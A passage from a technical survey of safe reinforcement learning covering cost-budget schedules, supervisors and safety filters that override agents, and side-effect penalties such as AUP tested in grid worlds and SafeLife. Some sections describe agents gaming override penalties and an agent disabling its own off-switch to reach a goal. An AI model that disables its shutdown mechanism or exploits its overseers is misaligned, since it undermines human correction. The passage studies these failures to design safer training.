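For the harder Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues used a preset schedule instead of either controller. They raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, one step every 200 epochs, regardless of the robot's record. They compared a PID multiplier that used this schedule and the remaining-budget variable with one that had a fixed budget of 25 and no such variable. They ran each version five times. Each cell in the table lists the number for the fixed budget first.

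| Task | Final reward | Final cost | Cost per 1,000 steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 26.2 / 25.2 | 25.6 / 24.6 | 25.1 / 17.7 |
| Point, button | 10.5 / 10.4 | 24.0 / 24.4 | 25.6 / 18.3 |
| Point, push | 10.5 / 10.3 | 23.6 / 25.9 | 22.8 / 17.7 |
| Car, goal | 27.5 / 24.0 | 22.7 / 25.3 | 25.5 / 17.8 |
| Car, button | 1.1 / 1.9 | 25.0 / 26.0 | 25.5 / 18.1 |
| Car, push | 6.7 / 8.0 | 19.4 / 17.6 | 20.1 / 14.4 |

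The schedule cut harm during training by 22% to 30%, roughly what would be expected from the lower budgets alone. If the four budgets last equally long, they average 17.5, which is 30% below 25. On the goal and button tasks, the robots used almost exactly their average budget. They did less harm because the limit permitted less, and there is no sign that the strict start taught them to be safer than the limit required.

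The schedule didn't make the finished policies safer, since both versions ended close to the same limit. Final rewards were similar on most tasks. The largest gap was on Car's goal task, where the schedule scored 3.5 points lower, but results there varied by more than 2 points in both versions. Cutting harm by more than a fifth with little or no loss of reward would be valuable for a robot whose mistakes have real consequences.

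This experiment can't isolate the schedule's effect, because only the scheduled version had the added variable, and on three of the six tasks the two versions also used different strengths for the proportional term. The close match with the average budget suggests that the schedule caused most of the reduction in harm, but it doesn't explain the differences in final reward.

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner comparison in *OmniSafe*, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. They trained agents that could observe the remaining budget, some with a fixed budget and others with a version of Simmer that uses a PID controller. The final limit was 25. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

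| Task | Fixed budget | Simmer |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2,979 / 16.8 | 2,945 / 16.2 |
| Walker, speed limit | 2,411 / 18.9 | 3,188 / 17.1 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 35.6 / 3.4 | 77.5 / 1.0 |
| Point, goal | 2.0 / 7.8 | 1.7 / 5.3 |
| Car, goal | −0.7 / 22.9 | 0.8 / 17.2 |

Simmer clearly improved the reward for Walker. Swimmer's average reward more than doubled, but it varied widely between runs. On three other speed-limit tasks, including Ant, the schedule made almost no difference to reward. On the goal tasks, both versions were so cautious that they achieved almost nothing, while a plain multiplier method got a reward of 18.5 with Point, with a safety cost of 23. One likely reason is that both versions limit harm in every episode, which is stricter than limiting the average. Gradually loosening the budget didn't solve this. These results are for finished policies, so they don't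 test Simmer's main purpose, which is to reduce harm during training.

### What a strict start can't prevent

Starting Simmer with a lower budget makes the first burst of violations smaller but doesn't eliminate it. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has to encounter some hazards before it can avoid them, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to prevent this without assuming more about the environment.

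The method also needs more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies, one for each budget. In the Safety Gym experiments, each budget lasted about 10.6 million steps. Longer training could therefore undo some of the reduction in harm from a lower limit. A robot trained at a harm rate of 17.5 causes as much total harm as one trained at 25 if it needs 43% more steps.

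Simmer also assumes that the agent can solve the task at every budget on the list. If the first budget is too tight, the robot may learn to stand still, as the walking robots did under full penalties. An agent may also exceed a strict budget. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) trained agents with the *Saute RL* method at budgets of 5 and 25. The lower budget reduced average cost in all 22 tasks, but the agents met it in five of the six speed-limit tasks and in none of the 16 navigation tasks. Reward was usually the same or lower. For Ant, the lower budget reduced cost from 17.5 to 3.9 and reward by only 7 points out of 2,711, so a designer has little reason to loosen the limit in such a task.

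### Starting with a loose limit

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, schedule the limit in the opposite direction. Their method trains a second network, called a safety critic, to predict the future cost of an action. It adds this prediction to the cost so far to get an estimated total x, and then multiplies the task reward by

f = b^d/(b^d − 1) × (1 − b^(x−d)),

where d is the limit and b is a constant, set to 3. The factor is 1 when the estimated total is zero and 0 when it reaches the limit. With a limit of 25, it is still 0.89 two units below the limit and 0.67 one unit below. One unit above the limit it is −2, and two units above it is −8, so progress that would have earned a reward now brings a large penalty. This works only if the task reward is positive. Above the limit, a negative reward would turn into a bonus, and a robot that loses reward by moving away from its goal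 could gain by doing so.

The method depends heavily on the critic, which makes poor predictions at first. If it overestimates future cost, the agent loses reward for harmless actions. Zhang and Guo also want the agent to learn about its environment before safety takes priority, because an agent that settles early into a safe area may never learn the task well. They therefore begin with a higher limit and lower it in a straight line:

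d′ = (η − (η − 1) × min(e_max, e)/e_max) × d,

where e is the epoch number, η is the starting multiple of the final limit and e_max is the epoch at which the final limit takes effect. They set η = 2, e_max = 50 and d = 25, so the limit falls by half a unit per epoch from 50 to 25. At 30,000 steps per epoch, this takes 1.5 million of the 10 million training steps.

On six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each, the method kept costs close to the limit and earned more reward than a plain multiplier. Zhang and Guo also tested the effect of the schedule alone by repeating the training with a fixed limit of 25. On the Point robot's easier goal task, the fixed limit gave much lower rewards early in training. On the harder goal task, which has more hazards, rewards were significantly lower and varied more between runs. Fixing the limit mainly affected reward rather than cost. This is direct evidence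 that a short period with a looser limit can help, though only from two tasks and one robot.

The starting limit of 50 hardly restricted the robot on the easier task, where Ji, Zhang and colleagues measured an average cost of 48 for a robot with no safety term. On the harder task, a robot trained without a safety term in *OmniSafe* had an average cost of 159, so a limit of 50 still required considerable caution.

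Other methods that begin with a loose limit rest on a similar argument. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe a robot whose early caution makes it settle on a roundabout route. If it first ignored the obstacles, it could find the direct route and then learn to avoid collisions along it. Their method adds an extra budget for harm that shrinks towards zero. In a test without it, the agent earned less reward but also did less harm. In a circling task with a simulated drone, their agent at first did almost as much harm as one trained without any limit.

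Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that preset schedules, including Simmer's, require expert knowledge. Their method starts with a loose budget and alternates between earning as much reward as the current budget allows and reducing cost without losing that reward. The resulting cost becomes the next budget. If this process settles at the wrong cost, a further step moves the budget towards the desired one. They say they aim for safety only at the end of training.

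*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) keeps the budget as close to the final one as possible while still giving the agent a useful learning signal. An untrained agent that can earn reward only by staying within the final budget may never earn any, and so have nothing to learn from. Keeping the budget close to its final value should permit less early harm than doubling it for every task.

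### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Starting with a strict limit mainly reduces harm during training, while starting with a loose one gives the agent experience that may lead to a better finished policy. Zhang and Guo's doubled limit makes sense in a simulator. The case for Simmer's strict start is stronger for a robot that learns among people, as long as the robot can still practise its task under the first limit.

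The experiments don't show which order produces the better policy. Each compares only one order with a fixed limit: Zhang and Guo test a loose start, and Sootla and colleagues test a strict one. Their learning algorithms also differ, and only Simmer's agent observes its remaining budget. A fair test would train all versions with the same algorithm, observations, number of steps and tuning effort, then evaluate them under the same final limit. It would measure the total harm done during training as well as each final policy's reward and harm.

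The schedules also permit different amounts of harm. Over 10,000 episodes, a fixed limit of 25 allows a total harm of 250,000. Simmer's four budgets, each used for a quarter of the episodes, allow 175,000, and Zhang and Guo's schedule allows about 269,000. A run with a constant limit of 17.5 would permit as much harm as Simmer's schedule. If both runs then had the same short final period at 25, any remaining difference between them would come from the order of the limits, not their average.

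## Agents trained under a supervisor that steps in

Even a strict limit on harm doesn't prevent an untrained agent's first accidents. A supervisor can prevent many of them by overriding dangerous actions before they take effect. The supervisor may be a human with a brake pedal, a backup controller that can only stop the agent safely, or a program called a safety filter that replaces a dangerous action with the nearest safe one. The safety term penalizes the agent for each override, and the caution weight sets the size of the penalty.

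Some supervisors are slow, expensive or available only in a laboratory, so designers often want the finished agent to work without one. They can lower the penalty during training, remove the supervisor, or do both.

### An override that ends the episode

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, built a supervisor from a backup policy and an estimate of how likely each action is to end in disaster. The backup policy takes over if the agent's proposed action is riskier than the backup's own by more than a set threshold. For example, if the backup policy would brake, at a 2% risk, and the threshold is 5 percentage points, the supervisor allows an action with a 6% risk but overrides one with a 10% risk. If even braking would almost certainly fail, no action can be much riskier, so the supervisor does not intervene.

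After an override, the backup policy steers the real agent to safety. In the training data, however, the episode ends there with a penalty and no further reward. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the lost future rewards can be worth up to 100 points. The effective weight on an override can therefore be much larger than the penalty.

Wagener and colleagues proved a bound on how dangerous the agent can be once the supervisor is gone. Suppose its policy scores ε less than the best possible policy in this modified task. Its chance of disaster, with later steps discounted, is then at most

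chance of disaster with the supervisor + ε/p,

where p is the size of the penalty. If ε is 0.05, a penalty of 1 adds at most 5 percentage points, while a penalty of 0.1 adds up to 50. The guarantee weakens as the penalty falls and disappears at zero.

The bound also requires that the agent always has at least one action the supervisor would allow. Otherwise a penalty may not deter the agent. For example, if an agent earns 1 point for entering a dead end where every action triggers an override one step later, entering is worth 1 − 0.99p, where p is the penalty. The agent will enter for any penalty below about 1.01. Discounting raises this threshold to 2.7 if the override comes 100 steps later, and to about 150 if it comes after 500. Penalties this large can destabilise training, but with a smaller one the agent learns to enter the dead end, and the supervisor no longer steps in after training.

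### Varying the penalty on a running robot

Wagener and colleagues tested different penalties on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. One part of its body had to stay within a certain range of heights, or the robot counted as having fallen. They used a simple supervisor that predicted the robot's height one step ahead and a planning supervisor that looked 16 steps ahead for a safe way to continue.

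With both types of supervisor, the robot learned to be safe sooner when penalties were larger, and it was safer after the supervisor was gone, but its final return was lower. Any penalty above zero was enough for the robot to learn safe behaviour with the planning supervisor, while the simple supervisor required a fairly large one. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the simple supervisor sometimes reacted only when the robot had no acceptable action left, as in the dead end.

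The penalty's effect on falls during training also depended on the supervisor. Under the planning supervisor, smaller penalties led to more falls, probably because the robot took more risks. The simple supervisor had already prevented every fall in the main experiments, where the penalty was 0.1, so a larger penalty could not have reduced falls further. Yet the same robots were consistently unsafe without that supervisor, so the researchers could not predict how a robot would behave alone from its perfect safety record under supervision.

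Each run kept its penalty fixed, so this experiment doesn't test a decaying weight. It does suggest that a low floor on the weight may be enough if the supervisor steps in early, but that the floor must be much higher if the supervisor waits until the last moment.

### A drone that learned with a filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, charged a simulated drone according to how much a filter had to change its commands. At every step, the filter checked whether the drone could still reach a safe state after the proposed command. If not, it applied the smallest correction that made this possible. The reward was

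r − α‖proposed command − applied command‖²,

where r pays for staying close to a figure-eight path and α is the caution weight. The drone could earn up to 250 points per flight, but the permitted space was 5% smaller than the path, so it could not follow the path exactly without breaking the limits.

They trained five agents at each weight and tested them from 100 starting points. The returns below leave out the penalty. The last row shows agents that trained without a filter or penalty.

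| Weight α | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter in training | 200.2 | 222.1 |

With the filter on, no agent broke the limits in these tests, and the weight hardly affected the return. When the researchers switched the filter off, every group of agents broke the limits, though less often at higher weights. The agents trained at weights of 0.1 and 1 could barely fly the path. At a weight of 10, the average return stayed the same, but returns varied widely between flights.

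A designer who looked only at filtered flights would choose a weight of 1 over 10, gaining 3 points. Without the filter, that choice would lose about 180 points. A weight that decays from 10 to 1 might cause the same loss without the designer noticing, although an agent that first trained at the higher weight might keep some of its skill.

The filter made training much safer. The drone broke its limits in about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for agents trained without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real drone with the filter on, and it earned 306 to 316 points out of 375, depending on the weight. They recommend keeping the filter after training.

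### Why agents come to depend on a filter

A filter that prevents harm also removes the experience from which the agent would learn to avoid it. Suppose the drone is near its speed limit and the filter allows a thrust of at most 0.6. Proposals of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 then all produce the same thrust and the same task reward, so without a penalty the agent has no reason to prefer 0.6.

The correction penalty restores the difference, since a proposal of 1.0 is penalized by 0.16α and one of 0.6 is not penalized. But the penalty is squared, so it is weak near the limit. A proposal of 0.7 is penalized by only 0.01α, which at α = 1 is 1% of the drone's maximum reward per step. This may be one reason some violations remained even at high weights.

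The agent also never practises recovering from a mistake, because the filter stops a slightly excessive command from doing harm. Without the filter, the same command can take the drone into a situation that never came up in training, where its next command may be worse. Errors that build up like this would explain why the return collapsed at low weights.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes a possible remedy but does not test it. The supervisor would still block the dangerous action, but a simulation would predict the action's result, and that prediction would be added to the training data so that the agent could learn about a crash without having one.

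### Removing the supervisor after training

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested them with and without their supervisors. They concluded that agents sometimes become dependent on the supervisor, that this is partly due to the random numbers used in training, and that a penalty for overrides makes it less likely. All the pendulum agents in their main comparison succeeded both with and without a supervisor, but many of the docking agents did not.

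More recently, *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) removed a filter from agents that had learned to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates from both studies.

| Task and training | With supervisor | Without supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D, penalty | 89% | 92% |
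| Obstacles, no penalty | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Obstacles, penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

In the docking task, the penalty was 0.001 for each step with an override, and the reward for docking was 1. An agent overridden on 100 steps therefore lost only a tenth of the docking reward, which may be why the 2D agents remained dependent on overrides. Hamilton and colleagues didn't vary the size of the penalty.

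In the obstacle task, agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty succeeded 51.4% of the time. Agents trained with only the filter did worse than that once it was removed. Agents trained with only the penalty succeeded 91.9% of the time, almost as often as agents trained with both (92.7%). The penalty therefore seems responsible for most of the safe behaviour that remained without the filter, while the filter prevented accidents during training and sped up learning.

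This penalty also differs from the drone's in that one part of it grows in direct proportion to how far a proposal breaks the safety rule. That part penalizes small breaches relatively more than a squared penalty would. Yang, Werner and colleagues used the same approach to train a humanoid robot in simulation. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

Agents may not need a supervisor if a simulator can make accidents harmless. Hamilton and colleagues trained some agents without a supervisor but with a penalty for actual violations, so these agents experienced the consequences of their mistakes. They found that these agents were consistently among the best when they had to act alone.

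Some direct evidence also counts against weakening the penalty. In *FAITH* (2026), which trains an agent together with a learned filter, cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter reduced safety and increased peak harm. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed the override and its penalty, and control of a simulated drone and a balancing cart became much worse. Because the test removed both together, it can't show which mattered more.

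### Withdrawing the supervisor in stages

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic teacher that chooses among several rescue controllers for a student agent. Each controller resets the student to a safe state when it gets into a particular kind of danger. The teacher switches between controllers as the student improves. The paper compares this to parents teaching a child to cycle, who may begin with training wheels, then run alongside, and finally let the child ride alone with knee pads. The teacher learns a good order for the controllers by training one student after another.

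The method limits the number of rescues instead of setting a direct penalty for each one. If the expected number of rescues plus the expected number of failures stays within the number of failures that the designer will accept after training, the student's policy is safe enough to use alone. For example, a student that needs 8 rescues and fails twice per 1,000 episodes would fail at most 10 times without the teacher, because each rescue prevented at most one failure. The algorithm enforces the limit by penalising rescues during training, so this method too relies on a caution weight. In two simulated environments, students trained this way earned at least as much reward as students without a curriculum. Even with imperfect rescue controllers, training was about a thousand times safer than with existing methods.

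*Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) describes a safeguard whose rules are relaxed in stages. The safeguard monitors the agent and penalizes it for breaking a rule, but never takes control. In a grid world based on the game Minecraft, the early rules forbid any contact with lava or with monsters called creepers. Later rules let the agent cross lava after it has taken wood to a workbench, where it can build a bridge, and touch creepers once it has the materials for a sword. Each new set of rules begins when the agent's return under the previous set has levelled off.

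Agents that went through these stages broke fewer rules and earned more reward than agents that trained on the final rules from the start. In a version of the shooting game Doom, they earned as much reward as agents with ordinary training and broke the fewest rules of any method tested. Omi and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to find security flaws in code. It learned when the instructions became more complex in stages, but made no meaningful progress when given only the final instructions.

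Lowering the caution weight would have reduced the penalty for every violation, including walking into lava without a bridge. The staged rules keep the full penalty for that and remove it only where the agent has the means to stay safe. This is a good reason to prefer stages when designers can say what makes an action safe. But Omi and colleagues compared their method with a fixed set of rules, and no experiment described here compares it with a falling weight.

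Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a student agent to drive a simulated car under a teacher that takes over when the car gets too close to other traffic for its speed. As the student's recent driving becomes safer, the teacher tolerates more risk before stepping in, and the reward for agreeing with the teacher shrinks. That reward grows again if the student becomes unsafe. Compared with a standard multiplier method, this method had 75% fewer crashes and a 6.9% higher average speed. Because it combines several changes, these results can't show how much the fading supervision contributed.

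Other researchers argue against withdrawing the supervisor. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) use the same safety filter during and after training. An agent trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks, which makes movement jerky and slow. Training with the filter teaches the agent to avoid needless overrides. The agent's dependence on the filter then matters only if the filter fails or someone removes it, so this approach suits a filter that can run permanently on the robot.

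### Two ways to game a penalty for overrides

An agent can learn to rely on its supervisor to prevent accidents. A delivery robot, for example, might approach every junction at full speed because the supervisor will brake for it. If this saves time worth 1 point per junction, it lowers the robot's total reward at a caution weight of 2 but raises it at any weight below 1. A schedule that lowers the weight whenever there have been no collisions would continue past 1, because the supervisor still prevents them all. For the same reason, a rule that raises the weight after collisions would never raise it. The schedule has to count overrides, or include test episodes in a simulator with the supervisor off.

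Wagener and colleagues end the episode at an override, which removes most of the benefit of relying on overrides because the robot can't go on to use the time it saved. Turchetta and colleagues' budget for rescues also limits how often a student can exploit its teacher.

An agent can also avoid interventions by staying away from places where the supervisor might act, even when its task requires going there. If the supervisor sometimes stops the robot at a narrow doorway, the robot may refuse all deliveries beyond it. Wagener and colleagues' analysis shows that a supervisor that would override the best policy 10% of the time could lower the agent's return by up to 20 points, even if the agent learns perfectly. This assumes a penalty of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum possible return of 100.

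Lowering the penalty makes the robot more willing to try the doorway, but doesn't help it get through if the supervisor keeps turning it back. In that case the supervisor has to become less strict, for example by using new data to correct its estimates of risk. A robot that avoids the doorway and one that is skilled at getting through it can both have very few overrides. Starting some test episodes right in front of the doorway would tell them apart.

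## Side-effect penalties in grid worlds: lowering the weight until the agent acts

A supervisor can override an action only if it recognises the danger, and designers can't list everything a robot might damage. Some researchers therefore penalise an agent for any large change to its surroundings. They want to prevent side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its reward has no term for vases.

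Designers can find the caution weight for such a penalty by lowering it between training runs instead of during one. They train an agent at a weight so high that it does nothing, then train new agents from scratch at lower and lower weights until one does its task. Earlier weights therefore have no effect on the final agent. Designers start with a high weight because the first agent to act should then still be cautious. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, described this as the most obvious way to set the weight, but doubted that it was safe.

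### Measuring impact by what the agent could still achieve

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It relies on the fact that serious damage interferes with many different goals. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases.

The agent receives a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. It learns how well it could do on each of them, although its actual task is something else. Let Q_i(s, a) be the discounted future reward that the agent could collect on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

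penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Gains in ability count as much as losses, because an agent that makes itself more capable, for instance by preventing its own shutdown, is harder to correct. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty a proportion, so it doesn't depend on the units of the extra rewards.

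Suppose the agent has two extra goals, worth 60 and 40 if it waits. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it can no longer be moved, lowers the second value from 40 to 10. The penalty is 30 and the scale is 100, so the agent loses 0.3λ. Pushing the crate aside, where it can still be moved, might change the values by only 5 in total, so the agent would lose 0.05λ.

The scale also fixes the highest weight at which an agent will finish its task. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the episode. After that the agent can earn nothing on any extra goal, so every Q_i(s, a) is zero and the penalty is

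Σ |0 − Q_i(s, ∅)| = Σ Q_i(s, ∅) = scale(s).

The fraction is exactly 1, so reaching the goal earns 1 − λ. At λ = 1.2, the agent would lose 0.2 by finishing, while waiting carries no penalty. So no agent finishes the task at a weight above 1, whatever the extra goals are.

In the crate example, the careful route earns about 1 − 1.05λ, which is better than waiting if λ is below 0.95. If the careful route takes two steps longer, the delay reduces the reward by about 0.008 at Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996. The agent then prefers to wedge the crate only when 0.25λ is less than 0.008, which means λ is below about 0.03. A designer who started with λ above 1 and lowered it in small steps would see the agent take the careful route long before it began wedging the crate.

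### Five small levels

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five levels, each a small grid with one possible side effect. They used 30 random extra goals and a default weight of λ = 0.67. One version learned by trial and error and looked one step ahead when comparing an action with doing nothing. Another had a perfect model of the level and looked nine steps ahead.

| Level | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | AUP, one step | AUP, nine steps |
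|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Correction | Disabling the agent's off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

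Turner and colleagues also varied the weight, λ, for the version that learned by trial and error. In the Options grid world, side effects began to appear when λ was small. They concluded that a designer can seemingly lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

The off-switch level is a counterexample. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch, so it must disable the switch to reach the goal. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and not reach the goal. A designer who kept lowering the weight until the agent reached its goal would always get an agent that disables its off-switch.

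The one-step version left the switch alone only at weights above 1, because its comparison missed the delayed effect of shutdown. Suppose an extra goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch now, this goal is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it waits a step, the goal is worth 249, since the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1. Comparing the action with an actual shutdown raises the penalty to 250, and the agent then left the switch alone at the default weight. Raising the weight on the one-step comparison protected the switch only by preventing the agent from finishing any task.

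A high weight also gives little protection during training. The agents that learned by trial and error acted at random for the first 4,000 of their 6,000 episodes, so they could do damage at any weight. Lowering the weight from run to run makes the finished agent safer, but it doesn't make training safer.

### When there is no useful and safe weight

Lowering the weight λ works only if some range of weights makes the agent both useful and safe. Suppose a good plan earns 0.5 with an impact of 1, and a disastrous one earns 1 with an impact of 10. The good plan beats doing nothing when λ is below 0.5, and the disastrous plan overtakes it when λ is below about 0.06. If the designer halves the weight after every run, at least three runs will fall between these two values. But if the disastrous plan has an impact of only 1.5, it beats doing nothing once λ drops below about 0.67, before the good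 plan does, and the agent goes straight from idle to dangerous, like the delivery robot on the crowded streets.

TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, worked out how large the gap has to be. In one example, utility runs from 0 to 1, the best and worst acceptable plans differ by at least 0.3, and every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any acceptable plan. Once an acceptable plan first appears, the weight can fall to a third of its level at that point before any catastrophe becomes the best plan. This guarantee concerns ratios, so it doesn't determine where to start. TurnTrout suggests first allowing about as much impact as making one paperclip, then increasing the allowance by that amount each time.

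Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that designers can assume such a gap exists. In their example, a designer lowers the weight for a million steps while the AI does nothing, and the next step skips the safe range. For a powerful AI, they think a safe range may not exist. People would report and discuss anything it did, which could affect economic policy or the future of AI research. If the AI can predict those effects, even a harmless action has a large impact.

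A poor measure of impact can also leave no weight at which the agent does its task safely. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of its waste. Suppose one reaction releases 1 tonne of poison, another releases 3 tonnes of oxygen, and both produce goods worth 10. With a penalty weight of λ, the poisonous reaction scores 10 − λ and the harmless one 10 − 3λ. Above λ = 10 the AI runs neither reaction, and at every positive weight below that it prefers the poisonous one. The designer would have to change the penalty so that it distinguishes poison from oxygen.

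Even if a safe range of weights exists, someone has to notice when the weight falls below it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that an agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers don't. The designers could mistake a harmful agent for a safe one and stop lowering the weight too late.

### The trade-off in SafeLife

SafeLife, a larger test, is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) gave agents three kinds of task: creating patterns of living cells, removing unwanted ones, and finding an exit. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the task reward. They measured side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end of an episode with those in a simulation where the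 agent never acted.

During training, they used a simpler penalty. An agent lost λ for each cell it changed from its starting state and got λ back if it restored the cell. They trained separate agents at several weights, raising the penalty gradually to its full size within each run. Each table entry gives the percentage of the task completed, then the side effects as a percentage of the possible maximum. Spawners are cells that create new yellow patterns at random.

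| λ | Removal | Creation | Removal with spawners | Creation with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 53 / 10 | 27 / 13 | – | – |
| 1.5 | 49 / 12 | 26 / 13 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 7 |
| 1.0 | 70 / 19 | 42 / 21 | 29 / 10 | 29 / 23 |
| 0.5 | 70 / 21 | 48 / 33 | 70 / 23 | 39 / 22 |
| 0 | 76 / 27 | 48 / 35 | 76 / 28 | 48 / 27 |

In the removal task without spawners, a penalty weight of 2 cut side effects by 63% and the amount of work completed by 30%, so the penalty made the agent more careful. With spawners, a weight of 1 cut both by a little over 60%, so that agent did less harm mostly because it did less work.

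Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a finer search over penalty weights. In the removal task, small weights had little effect on performance or safety. Performance dropped quickly at about λ = 0.35, but side effects fell to near zero only at higher weights, so agents trained with weights in between did their task badly and still caused harm.

If a designer lowered the weight through this range, the safe but idle agent would become harmful before it became useful. A designer who stopped as soon as the agent began to act would end up with one that was neither safe nor effective. Smaller steps wouldn't help, because the search found no weight that gave a good compromise.

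For the creation task, Weights & Biases combined the results into one score:

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − episode length/1,000) − 200 × side effects.

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero. Every trained agent scored below zero, so lowering the weight until the agent acted would have reduced its score at every setting.

In the navigation levels, the agent can walk through a region of fragile green patterns or one of yellow patterns that soon grow back after a disturbance. A safe agent should choose the yellow region. Wainwright and Eckersley found that raising λ from 0 to 0.1 reduced the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7%, while side effects rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.65. In the later search, larger weights tended to reduce side effects, but agents did not reliably learn to choose the yellow region at any weight.

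The penalty measured the agents' side effects poorly. It compared cells with their starting state, so the constantly changing yellow region made the penalty large whatever the agent did. The agents also had no memory and often walked in circles when they met an obstacle. A better penalty or network might reveal a useful range of weights that these experiments missed.

### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replaced this cell-by-cell penalty with AUP. SafeLife has billions of states, far too many to learn a separate random reward for each, so they trained a network to compress the screen into a single number and used that number as the only extra goal. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

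| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Creation, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creation with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removal | About 75% | About the same |

These results show that a penalty can reduce harm without reducing the task reward, at least for agents that are still far from perfect. The researchers suspect that the penalty also helped the agents learn. They tested the agents on the levels used in training, so the results are weaker evidence for how the agents would do on new levels.

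Within each run, they raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, for the same reason that engineers begin training walking robots with small penalties. They also tried final values of 0.5, 1 and 5 for λ on the easier creation task. The agent was more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving at 1 and 5.

This partly supports lowering the final weight from run to run, since the first agent to move would have been a cautious one. However, an agent's idleness doesn't necessarily mean that its final weight is too high. If the weight had risen more slowly, the agent might have learned to work carefully at a final weight of 1. A designer who sees only that the agent is idle could lower the final weight more than necessary.

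### Recent ways to choose the weight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that AUP has no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and they try to set it without this search. In their system, several evaluators score each action an agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. They adjust λ while the agent is in use, following the rule from Lekeufack and colleagues, which raises it after a failure and lowers it slightly after a safe action.

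They prove that, under mild conditions, a high enough λ always makes the agent choose the default. If the default is harmless, the rule has the safe level it needs, and the long-run failure rate stays at or below the target. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but someone still has to detect each failure. Because the rule adjusts the weight in response to past failures, it suits small, repeated harms better than a single irreversible one.

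Another approach scales the penalty so that different kinds of change are easier to compare. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change one feature of their surroundings while leaving the others alone. If a feature ranges from 0 to k, the method weights changes to it by λ/k, so no feature can contribute more than λ to the penalty. This scaling didn't produce one weight that worked for every learning algorithm, and the paper used λ = 10 for two algorithms and λ = 2 for a third.

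Designers can also rank their objectives instead of weighting them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) first limits harm, then lets a separate objective choose among the options within that limit. It contrasts this with earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, who put the task first and reduced side effects only as far as they could without exceeding an allowed loss of performance. With either order, designers must still choose how much harm or lost performance to accept.

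### The vase that goes back on the belt

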